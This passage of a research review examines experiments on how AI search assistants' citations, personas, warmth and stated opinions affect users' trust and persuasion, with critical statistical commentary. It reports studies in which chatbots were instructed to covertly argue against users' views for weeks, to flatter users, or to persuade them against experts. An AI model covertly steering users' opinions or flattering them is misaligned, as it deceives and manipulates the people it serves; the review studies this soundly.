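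Trust in AI seems to matter to some extent, but the evidence on how is contradictory. Xu and colleagues found that people with more general trust in AI moved further towards the summaries on several measures. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to slanted material. One possible explanation is that Xu and colleagues asked about trust after participants had seen the summary, so people it had just persuaded may have rated AI more highly. Topic may matter too, since one experiment dealt with health and the other with an unfamiliar voting system.

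The voting experiment also measured belief in the machine heuristic, and people who held it more strongly were more susceptible to the slanted material. That fits Sundar's theory and suggests that general questions about trust miss the difference between believing AI is accurate and believing it is impartial. Someone who doubts its accuracy and still assumes it is impartial might check a figure in an AI summary but not wonder which arguments the summary left out.

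Prior knowledge offered some protection in both experiments. People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected by the slant and the flattery, and Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits worked best on people who knew little about the topic. Opinions also shifted a lot on unknown Australian politicians but were hard to change on American controversies. These results suggest that a search assistant's slant has the most influence on topics where readers have no view yet, and many people use search engines to look up such topics.

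### Does the search page add anything?

There is an objection to using any of these experiments as evidence of borrowed authority: none of them includes the plain-page comparison that a direct test needs. A one-sided paragraph about raw milk might change minds anywhere, including on a leaflet. The shift of about 0.38 points that Xu and colleagues measured therefore combines two things:

measured shift = effect of the text + extra effect of the search setting

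If the same 100 words moved people by 0.38 points on a blank page, the search setting would add nothing. If they moved people by only 0.20 points there, the setting would add the other 0.18, almost half the total. The published figures fit both cases, so they don't show how much the search setting adds. The same is true for the answer boxes and Sharma's opinionated assistant.

The objection applies less to Li and Aral, who held the words constant, so differences in content can't explain their results on references and highlighting. But every one of their groups saw a search-style answer, so they tested features within a search setting and not the setting itself. Similarly, the sycophancy result in the voting experiment distinguishes the effect of tone from that of the material's slant, but not from that of the search context.

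The simulated voice assistant had no results page and shifted votes by 43.8% with one answer, compared with 38.6% for the answer box above balanced results. If search pages added a lot of authority, one might expect the box to shift more votes. This is weak, indirect evidence, because the two experiments used different politicians and wording, and the voice assistant gave specific claims while the box mostly gave a verdict.

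*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison between chat and search, although it was mainly about facts. It began with a survey of 2,499 UK adults just after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, and perhaps 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information before the election. Of those who had, 87% found the information accurate and 62% considered the chatbots politically neutral.

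The researchers then ran experiments with 2,858 people. In the first, participants rated true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy, researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine, and then rated the statements again. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by about the same amount. Participants' political opinions on the topics they researched also shifted slightly in a progressive direction, by similar amounts in the two groups. Research with the chatbot took about two minutes less than with the search engine.

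These chatbots mostly did not search the web, so they could gain little authority from a search engine. They still changed people's beliefs about as much as web search did, which suggests that an assistant can influence beliefs without a search setting. The result doesn't rule out that a search setting adds influence, because participants in the two groups read different material and some search engines may have shown their own AI summaries.

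Luettgau and colleagues' results do not establish that chat and search were equal. They decided in advance that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale would be too small to matter. The estimated difference was 0.02, but the range of plausible values ran from −0.09 to 0.13, and all of it would have to fall within those limits to show equivalence. The average gain in knowledge was 0.26 on the same scale, so a difference half that size remains possible.

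In a second experiment, they instructed GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side or to back whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed people's beliefs in true and false statements more than the standard chatbot did. Two differences may explain why sycophancy had an effect in the voting experiment but not in this one. The British topics were far more familiar than ranked-choice voting, and an instruction to agree with users may show up less clearly in a factual conversation than flattery that the researchers had built into the answers.

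These comparisons suggest that an answer's authority comes mostly from its content, and the results can be explained without a large boost from appearing on a search page. A small boost could easily have gone unnoticed, because none of these experiments was designed to detect one. A search engine can also give an assistant's opinions influence without giving them authority. It shows them to people who only came to look something up, and the first answer-box experiment found that people who get an answer at the top of the page open fewer of the links below it.

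## Experiments on citations

The numbered links in an answer are the clearest sign that a search took place, and they could influence readers in three ways. In the invented answer about banning cars from a city centre, the link to the council's traffic count gives readers a reason to believe the figure of 40,000 cars, because they could look it up (direct support). The link might also make the whole answer look researched, so that readers trust all of it a little more (a whole-answer effect). And it might make them more willing to accept "I'd go ahead with a ban", which has no link (spillover). Only spillover would give a search engine's authority to an assistant's opinion.

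Researchers have tested the whole-answer effect several times. No published experiment appears to have isolated spillover, so the evidence on it is indirect.

### Real and random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the citations did not affect what the answers said. In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten of their own questions into a plain web form. ChatGPT answered, and the researchers' software cut each answer to at most three sentences. Some participants saw only this text. For the others, the software searched Google for pages that matched the finished answer and added one or five bracketed citation numbers at the end. Sometimes it substituted pages found for other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about sales software.

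Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT never saw the cited pages, so the gain of about 0.4 points came from how the answer looked, or perhaps from the short delay while the software searched.

The abstract states that the gain held even when the citations were random, but the regression in the supplement makes this look doubtful. Citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, which leaves random citations only about 0.13 points ahead of none. Ding and colleagues don't report a test of that difference across all answers.

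But the penalty for random citations is hard to explain. Relevant and random citations both appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. To lower the average by 0.27 points, irrelevance would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by roughly 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations.

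Chance may explain much of the penalty for random citations. Each person gave ten ratings, and the regression treated all of them as independent. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.3 (a guess), the true uncertainty is √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, times the reported figure. With that correction, the gain from having citations would remain statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would not. The effect of a citation's mere presence could therefore be from about 0.1 to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

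On average, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues expected this, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On this view, a citation can raise trust by making it possible to check an answer, even if nobody does. It is unclear whether checking lowered trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. After seeing a random citation, participants did not trust later answers less.

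Some questions invited a judgement, such as what should happen to people whose ancestors owned slaves. Participants trusted answers to political questions more than other answers, by about 0.3 points, perhaps because they worded the political questions to fit their own views. But Ding and colleagues did not test whether citations increase trust in opinions more than in facts.

Other evidence suggests that the presence of a link matters more than its quality. Li and Aral found that one invalid reference made no measurable difference to trust. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports a survey in which reference numbers raised trust in the model but did not make it easier to judge a response's accuracy.

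### Votes from ordinary users and from researchers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions on a public website. Each voter saw answers from two anonymous search assistants and chose the better one. Answers with more citations tended to win.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations and irrelevant ones had almost the same positive association with winning (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with winning. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also be better in other ways.

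Miroyan and colleagues found that some irrelevant citations were attached to inferences that strayed slightly from what the page stated, much like a forecast that the car ban would clean the air by a fifth. Answers to requests for recommendations also contained more citations than answers to factual lookups, 6.9 on average against 5.7, so the assistant's advice may often have more links around it than a plain fact does.

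Researchers judging answers in their own fields seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025) gathered similar votes on scientific questions and reported a clear preference for relevant, correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of those votes from 102 researchers. An answer with many more citations than its rival (one standard deviation) was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider mix of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

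In a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that judges marked answers down when the citation numbers in the text did not match the reference list. The judges in both sets knew the subject and could consult the cited papers, so comparing them with ordinary users can't show which of these made them more careful.

### Sources beside contested policy questions

All these studies measured trust or preference. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) also measured whether people's views changed on matters of opinion. The researchers asked 394 US adults to write a short essay on universal health care, regulating misinformation on social media, or editing human genes in ways that children inherit. Each participant had at least four exchanges with a search assistant built on a Perplexity model.

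One group saw no sources, although the assistant still used them. The other four saw the same source details in different layouts:

- a list that stayed closed until the user clicked it
- a card that popped up when the user pointed at a citation
- a list at the foot of each answer
- a sidebar, always visible, that kept each source level with the text citing it

Participants hovered over sources far more often than they opened them. They moved the mouse over source cards about 25 times on average with the foot-of-answer list and the sidebar, compared with about four or five times in the other two layouts. Average clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with pop-up cards to 0.85 with the closed list.

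Only the sidebar increased the change in agreement, relative to showing no sources (β = 1.89, p < 0.05). None of the layouts had a clear overall effect on how credible people found the assistant. If the agreement result is real, it suggests that keeping sources in constant view can make a case more persuasive without making it seem more credible. Hardly anyone read the source pages, so any added persuasion would have to come from the titles, site names and short extracts on the cards.

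But there is good reason to doubt this result. It is the only significant coefficient of the eight that He and Liu report for agreement. If all eight were independent and reflected only noise, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three (1 − 0.95⁸). They report 72 such coefficients across nine outcomes.

The coefficient is also easy to misread. The model lets the effect of each layout vary with the number of citations, and the paper doesn't mention centring that number on its average. If it wasn't centred, 1.89 is the estimated effect of a sidebar with no citations, and the estimate falls by 0.06 with each citation. Participants in a later experiment with a similar assistant saw about 26 citations each, and at that number the estimate would be 1.89 − 26 × 0.06 = 0.33. The 0.06 is uncertain, however, and He and Liu interpret the lack of a significant interaction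 as a sign that the sidebar works without many citations.

The model also adjusts for how often people pointed at sources, which can distort comparisons between layouts because the layout itself changed how often they did so. The paper is a preprint, and the outcome is the change in people's ratings over a session of about 18 minutes. People rated their agreement with a proposal, such as universal health care, not with a view the assistant had expressed.

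*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared the same four layouts on the same three topics with 372 new participants, who this time had to cite at least four sources in their essays. Even so, they had source pages open for an average of between 23 seconds (with pop-up cards) and 69 seconds (with the closed list), in sessions that typically lasted about 23 minutes. Layout made no clear difference to trust in the assistant.

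A language model scored the essays for critical thinking. With few citations, people who had the sidebar wrote weaker essays than people who had the closed list, but their scores improved as citations increased. Based on the rounded coefficients, the two groups appear to have scored the same at about 18 citations. He and Liu think this is probably because a permanent display saves people from keeping track of many sources in their heads. The assistant had instructions to stay balanced and not to express personal opinions, so the experiment can't show how people treat an opinion with sources beside it.

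### Do citations protect people who open them?

A defender of citations could reply that they are meant to be opened, and that readers who open them are better off. The best evidence for this is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered experiment in which 308 US adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer was a sentence, shown alone or with an explanation, three links, or both.

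| | Bare answer | Links only | Explanation only | Explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Rating of Theta's justification when it was wrong (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.90 | 5.51 | 5.44 |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

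Adding only links made people follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Adding only explanations made them follow both more often. Real search assistants usually give an explanation and links together, and in that format people followed wrong answers almost as often as when they saw a one-sentence answer with neither. An assistant's opinion also tends to come with reasons, so explanations may matter as much as links.

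When Theta was wrong and provided links, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened one and 24.2% if they didn't. Without links, they answered correctly 19.5% of the time. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

Less reassuringly, adding three links to a bare wrong answer raised people's rating of its justification by more than a point (bottom row of the table). The linked pages were mostly accurate, so they would often have contradicted the answer, but people opened a link only 28% of the time. This looks like a whole-answer effect, and it occurred even though agreement fell. Links can evidently make a wrong answer look better justified and still help some readers reject it.

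Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might do harm by making an answer look trustworthy. The links they used were real and relevant. But *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's medical AI Overviews, found that the cited pages did not support about half of the statements the auditors could score. Readers may not notice, since the Copilot users in Seymour's study felt no need to check citations.

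The reply is also weaker for opinions than for facts. A reader can check Theta's answer by opening a page about South America, but the council's traffic count will only confirm that there are 40,000 cars, not whether to ban them. A careful reader might notice that the recommendation is missing and conclude that the assistant made it up. But a reader might also see that the number is correct and trust the rest of the paragraph more, in which case checking would increase spillover. Kim and colleagues used only questions with objective answers, so we can't tell from their results which reaction is more common.

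### The sentence with no link

Ratings of whole answers can't reveal spillover, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an answer has four cited facts and one uncited opinion, and that a reader's trust in the answer is the average of their trust in its five sentences. Adding the links raises that average by 0.4 points. Three quite different reactions would produce the same result:

| | Change for each cited fact | Change for the uncited opinion | Change for the whole answer |
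|---|---|---|---|
| Direct support only | +0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Spillover | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Contrast | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Readers could plausibly trust an unlinked opinion less by contrast with the linked facts around it. In Kim's experiment, 29 people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it came without links, and one called missing links "a red flag". The contrast would arise if readers applied the same standard to single sentences.

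To tell these reactions apart, researchers would have to ask people to rate the cited and uncited sentences in one answer separately. No published study appears to have done so. The nearest is *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), in which people rated the accuracy of ten statements one at a time. Some participants saw a citation with every statement, others saw computer code, and others saw no support. This design can measure how a citation affects the rating of the statement it supports, but no participant saw both cited and uncited statements.

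*CiteEval* (2025), which proposes a way to grade citations, describes how spillover might work inside a single sentence. Its example is a sentence about network hubs and switches with one citation at the end. The source supports the half about hubs, but the model supplied the half about switches from its training. The citation "may mislead users into trusting the whole statement", but omitting it would make the supported half look unsupported. The word "comparable" in the car-ban answer raises the same problem. *CiteEval* argues for its warning but does not test it on readers.

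In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers and asked which they trusted more, first without and then with information about how well supported each answer was. Participants often relied on sources to choose between answers to factual questions, but tended to dismiss them for subjective ones, such as which Marvel film is best. One wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". If most readers think this way, links may add little authority to an assistant's opinions.

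Written comments from so few people are weak evidence for that conclusion, and Łajewska and Balog call the findings preliminary. The weaker answers also came with an explicit notice that they had no traceable source, which real products rarely provide. The participants commented on questions that were obviously matters of taste. Whether to ban cars from a city centre, by contrast, is partly a factual question, and a reader who expects sources for the facts may not notice which parts of the answer are the assistant's own judgement.

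## Experiments on the assistant's personality and voice

A persona could increase or reduce the authority of a recommendation such as "I'd go ahead with a ban". In several experiments published in 2026, researchers gave chatbots different personas and measured how credible people found them, whether people agreed with them and whether people checked their answers. The researchers varied the persona but not the setting, so the results can't show whether a search engine adds to a persona's influence.

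### Traits and credibility

In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) had GPT-4 answer three questions: which five landmarks to visit in Iceland, how to make garlic lemon spaghetti, and what happens in the film *Song of the Sea*. GPT-4 then rewrote each answer in the style of a person high or low in one of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Each of the 190 participants saw screenshots of three chats (one high, one low and one not rewritten) and rated how believable, accurate, trustworthy, biased and complete the information was.

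| Trait | Credibility, high version (1 to 7) | Credibility, low version | p | Coefficient for the trait as participants perceived it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (organised, dependable) | 5.57 | 3.85 | < 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Agreeableness (kind, trusting) | 4.83 | 3.81 | < 0.001 | +0.12 |
| Openness (curious, original) | 4.87 | 5.06 | 0.37 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Extraversion (sociable, energetic) | 4.71 | 5.34 | 0.03 | −0.06 (p = 0.06) |
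| Neuroticism (anxious, tense) | 4.58 | 5.20 | 0.02 | −0.19 |

The last column comes from a second analysis, which used participants' own ratings of the chatbot's personality and adjusted for the other traits. The finding on extraversion is the least certain. A common correction for five comparisons requires a p-value below 0.01. Neither extraversion nor neuroticism meets that threshold, and only neuroticism has clear support from the second analysis.

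The effect of conscientiousness is large, but it may have little to do with the chatbot's personality. The highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the least conscientious ones 141, and the longer answers included more information, such as exact cooking times and a reminder to book tours early. The careless version of the recipe included the instruction "Garlic, chop up a few cloves". A reader could rate that recipe as less complete without forming any view of the chatbot's personality. The second analysis adjusts for length but not for detail. It also relies on personality ratings that participants gave after rating credibility, so some may have called the chatbot dependable because they already believed its answer.

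The agreeable chatbot's advantage seems to come mainly from the disagreeable one's low score. The agreeable version scored 4.83, lower than the introverted and calm versions that other participants saw. Byeon and colleagues don't report scores for the original answers, before GPT-4 rewrote them, so their results show that some characters are more credible than others, but not whether any character is more credible than the original answers.

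The experiment also left out opinions, the kind of answer most relevant here. The researchers started with six types of question from earlier work on question-and-answer sites and dropped the three that ask for preferences or personal opinions, because they wanted to study searches for knowledge and practical guidance. As a result, no participant judged a chatbot's view on anything contested. The question about Iceland comes closest, since a list of "must-visit" landmarks is a recommendation. Participants found the answer about the film's plot less credible than the other two, so there is no sign that they rated advice lower for being advice. But the experiment used only one question of each type, so the difference could just as well be due to the film.

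*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) did more to separate the effects of warmth and competence. In the study, 115 people, with an average age of about 21, chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale. Raising warmth increased trust by 0.60 points, with nearly all of the gain between minimal and medium.

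Competence raised trust most but, unlike warmth, did not make the chatbot seem more human, which suggests that a persona is not the main reason people trust an assistant. As with conscientiousness, part of the effect on trust reflects the answers themselves, because a chatbot told to be less competent gives worse ones. For the other 57 people, the researchers varied empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed more understanding of the user's state of mind, but not when it appeared to share the user's feelings.

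Kadambi and colleagues also assigned some participants to discuss biology or American history and others to discuss healthy living or their relationships. Sundar's theory predicts that a human-like presence helps credibility on social and emotional matters. The personal topics made the chatbot seem more human but did not clearly affect trust. Each half of the study had only about 29 people per type of topic, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

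### A friendly chatbot that is wrong

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied what people do when an assistant misleads them, which credibility ratings don't show. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot with web search suggested an answer to each, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could also use any website or other AI tool, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

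Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the other half used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. The researchers had the chatbot rewrite the neutral answers in the warm style, so both versions gave the same information. The table shows the estimated effect of the warm style. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of agreeing (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing) are twice as high with the warm chatbot.

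| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot, all questions | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.347 |

If a person has a 40% chance of accepting a neutral chatbot's wrong answer, an odds ratio of 2.1 would raise that chance to about 58%. The odds ratio is a very imprecise estimate, though, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.9.

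Yazan and colleagues emphasise that people agreed more with the warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong, and suggest that warmth sways people who have found conflicting information and are unsure. The table gives little support for limiting the effect to wrong answers. The estimates for wrong and right answers are almost the same, differing by much less than their margins of error, although one falls just below the usual threshold for significance and the other just above it. A simpler reading is that warmth may make people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which would do harm when it is wrong but help when it is right.

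Few participants seemed aware of any influence. When the researchers asked them how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those saw it as a drawback.

### Warmth in an argument with experts

The same three researchers then ran an experiment on opinions, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They invented a city called Harborview that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, leaving less for other public services. The 407 British participants said whether they approved of this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and answered both questions again.

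The assistant drew on the same prepared arguments for every participant. The arguments on both sides deliberately contained no factual claims, so participants had to weigh one opinion against another. The assistant did not tell them how to decide, but it argued that the budget was too high and encouraged them to reconsider. Of these studies, this study comes closest to testing the effect of an assistant's opinion, though it had no search engine or citations, and participants had no personal stake in the decision.

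The researchers varied the assistant's warmth, again with praise and emojis, and whether it explained its arguments through the participant's own job, studies or hobbies, which they call contextualization. The plain assistant, with neither feature, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and contextualization alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points. The assistant with both features reduced confidence about as much as the plain one (3.6 points less, p = 0.29).

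These differences are uncertain. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 9.5 points, so it was somewhat too small to detect effects of 7 points reliably, and experiments that are too small tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect. The separate effects of warmth and tailoring also stopped being statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. But warmth and tailoring themselves changed length and readability, so the adjustment doesn't show whether manner or wording was responsible.

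Style made no detectable difference to decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it later approved it. An assistant's opinions can apparently change many decisions even without a persona, at least when people know nothing else about the subject. But the assistant also had the last word, and its arguments might have been just as persuasive on a plain page.

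### Why the results on warmth differ

In these experiments, warmth raised trust and perhaps agreement with wrong answers, but it reduced persuasion and did not change decisions. Much of this apparent conflict may come from differences in how cold the comparison chatbot was. Participants in both of Yazan's studies rated the neutral chatbots above the midpoint for warmth (4.78 and 4.49 out of 7). Adding emojis to such a chatbot is like moving from medium to maximal warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, which produced no clear gain in trust. The large differences appeared when one version was cold or disagreeable. A search assistant that is already polite may therefore gain little from being more cheerful.

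The tasks also differed in ways that may have changed the effect of warmth. In the quiz, participants received £0.10 for each question, had to find one right answer and often met sources that disagreed, so a friendly tone could sway their choice. In the flood scenario, the assistant presented only counterarguments to the experts' advice, and its praise may have looked like salesmanship. Yazan and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they tested neither.

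The conclusion also depends on which outcome is measured. In the flood experiment, the confidence ratings suggest that warmth backfires, but the decisions to approve the budget suggest that it has no effect. A shift of a few points in confidence may be too small to turn a yes into a no. The sample sizes also leave a wide range of plausible effects in each study, so a small increase in agreement with a warm assistant would fit both the quiz results and the decisions about Harborview.

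### Persona and checking

A persona could also affect authority indirectly, by making people more or less likely to look at the sources. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, tested this with a simulated health assistant called Coda. Their 57 participants clicked through a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health. Each of Coda's three answers linked to two pages, one styled like a scientific journal and the other like popular media. One answer contained an error that did not appear in the linked pages.

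Coda spoke either in a scientific style, with statistics and technical terms, or in a friendly one, with emojis and jokes. The friendly version shows how easily a persona can add an opinion to an answer. It explained that filtered coffee is less likely to harm cholesterol levels than boiled coffee, then added that "it's tastier too!" The scientific version made no such remark. The researchers did not ask whether anyone thought the comment about taste came from the linked pages, although an answer like this would be a good way to test that.

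Of the 57 participants, 38 opened no links. The persona did not clearly affect how many different links people clicked, but those who saw the friendly version loaded source pages more often, counting repeat visits. Degachi and colleagues had predicted this because they expected a scientific tone to sound so certain that people would see no need to check. The 17 participants with low health literacy instead opened more sources with the scientific version, possibly because they found it harder to understand.

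The evidence for the overall difference is weak. The researchers used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its average. The average number of page loads was 3.6, but the variance was about 58 because four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each. Other variables in the model may explain some of that excess. But if the remaining variance were even four times the average, the true uncertainty would be twice the reported figure, and z would shrink from −2.7 to about −1.4, which chance could easily produce. The estimated coefficient of −71 also casts doubt on the result. Taken literally, it means that the scientific persona divided page loads by a 31-digit number for the model's reference group.

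Coda's persona had no significant effect on how often people agreed with it, how much they trusted it or how many questions they answered correctly. In a separate check of the materials, people picked the role of "health expert" in 28 of 42 instances for the scientific version and 11 of 44 for the friendly version. So a style can make an assistant seem like an expert without measurably increasing trust in it. But with about 28 people per group, the study would probably have missed any difference in trust smaller than three quarters of a standard deviation. Average trust was above the neutral point for both versions, even though each had given a wrong answer.

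People in Yazan's quiz checked much more. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question, and 63 opened none at all. The warm style made no clear difference, but people who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. Participants checked the chatbot's answers by searching for themselves, and only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to.

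Degachi and colleagues counted clicks on links inside a simulated chat, while Yazan and colleagues recorded visits to any site and put a "Web Search" button next to each question. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. The low click rates in the citation experiments may therefore understate how much people check when they have an easy alternative. Visits to ordinary web pages had no clear link with accuracy, although people who tended to consult other AI tools did better.

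### Chatbots compared with people

In February 2024, a German team had 1,059 adults read the same text about nanoparticles in sunscreen, which ended by recommending sunscreen that contains them. Some thought the text came from a chatbot called ChatAI, others from a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants found the scientist more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and the scientist's information more credible (5.38 against 4.96).

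The team also varied the format. Some participants saw the whole text at once under headings, and others watched it appear as a chat, with typing indicators. The researchers expected the chat to seem less objective, because a conversation feels human and might weaken the machine heuristic. Instead, people found the information more objective when it arrived as a chat, whether it came from the chatbot or the scientist. They also found it more credible and its source more trustworthy. A conversational format may therefore add some credibility independently of any character. This matters for products such as AI Mode, where the same information can move from a results page into a chat.

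In an earlier experiment with 508 people in October 2023, the team tested a note warning that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The note did not clearly change trust or credibility. It lowered perceived objectivity, but by less than the threshold the researchers had set in advance for an effect that mattered. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had read on the chatbot's data sources, but excluding them left the results much the same.

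People may give in to a chatbot more easily than to an ordinary person, even though they seem to trust it less than a professor. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade everyone to take the opposite view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

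In pilot studies, many people described AI as unable to hold a genuine opinion, or as having a fixed position that somebody had programmed. Tomaino's explanation is that this belief made arguing seem pointless, and people who did not defend their position became more open to the other one, even though there seems little reason to adopt a view that nobody really holds.

If that explanation is right, an assistant's opinion can gain influence without gaining authority. The explanation also suggests that a more human-like persona could be less persuasive than a plain AI, because users might see it as someone worth arguing with. Tomaino's comparison doesn't test this, because it varied whether people thought they were talking to an AI, not how human-like the AI's persona was.

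These findings are compatible with the German results. The sunscreen study compared the chatbot with an expert and measured ratings, without a conversation. Tomaino compared an AI with an anonymous stranger and measured changes of opinion after a conversation. A search assistant falls somewhere between the two, because many people read its answer once, as they would a leaflet, and only some go on to question it.

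### Opinions that users did not ask for

All these studies showed people an answer and asked for a reaction within minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead followed 3,160 people who used a chatbot in daily life. The researchers first recorded their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. For the next eight weeks, some people had an ordinary chatbot, while the rest had one with hidden instructions to argue against their position whenever the topic could come up without arousing suspicion, for example in a conversation about the economy.

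At the end of the experiment, some randomly chosen users of the ordinary chatbot had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income. That conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times the shift of 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument.

Velez and colleagues attribute the small covert effect mainly to lack of opportunity, since conversations in which a chatbot could argue about basic income rarely arise naturally. Their average therefore includes many people whom the chatbot may never have tried to persuade. If, for illustration, only one user in ten had such a conversation, the average effect on those users would be 0.034 ÷ 0.1 = 0.34 standard deviations, almost the same as for the open conversation. The result is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden agenda changes few minds overall, but it doesn't show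 that an unannounced opinion has little effect on people who encounter it.

Someone who types "is basic income a good idea?" into a search engine has already raised the topic, so the rarity that limited the covert chatbot would not protect them. But a typical search answer is much shorter than a persuasive conversation and may contain too little information to be as effective. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was reliably more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage appeared to come from supplying large amounts of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

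On its own, "I'd go ahead with a ban" contains almost no information. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right about what makes AI persuasive, most of the recommendation's influence would come from the reasons given with it, and in a search answer many of those reasons are sourced statements.

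## How people use and rate search assistants: observation and surveys

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own questions and can ignore an answer or look elsewhere. Researchers have interviewed people as they searched, recorded their clicks and asked how much they trust AI answers. None of these studies separated an assistant's opinions from its sourced statements, but some show where people think the answers come from.

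### Thinking aloud with Copilot

Seymour and colleagues watched 20 students at King's College London use Copilot in Edge and say what they were thinking as they did so. The students asked about the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, then planned a weekend trip that included a museum and a restaurant. All had used other AI assistants, mostly ChatGPT, but none had used Copilot.

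The students most often described Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. This is roughly right, because Copilot searches Bing and writes from what it finds. But the study's set-up may have encouraged this view. The interviewers began by asking Copilot about the day's weather, to show that it had live information, and Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked.

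When the interviewers asked how Copilot decided what to include, most students said it went by popularity. Different students meant the highest-ranked pages, the most visited pages, the points that most pages repeat, or the answers that earlier users had liked. One student thought Copilot had suggested a place by checking which locations were within walking distance of each other. None of these explanations involves a judgement by the assistant. Someone who thinks this way would probably assume that a recommended restaurant was just popular or nearby, and so mistake an opinion for something the search had found. Seymour and colleagues did not ask where individual sentences came from, so they can't say how often this happened.

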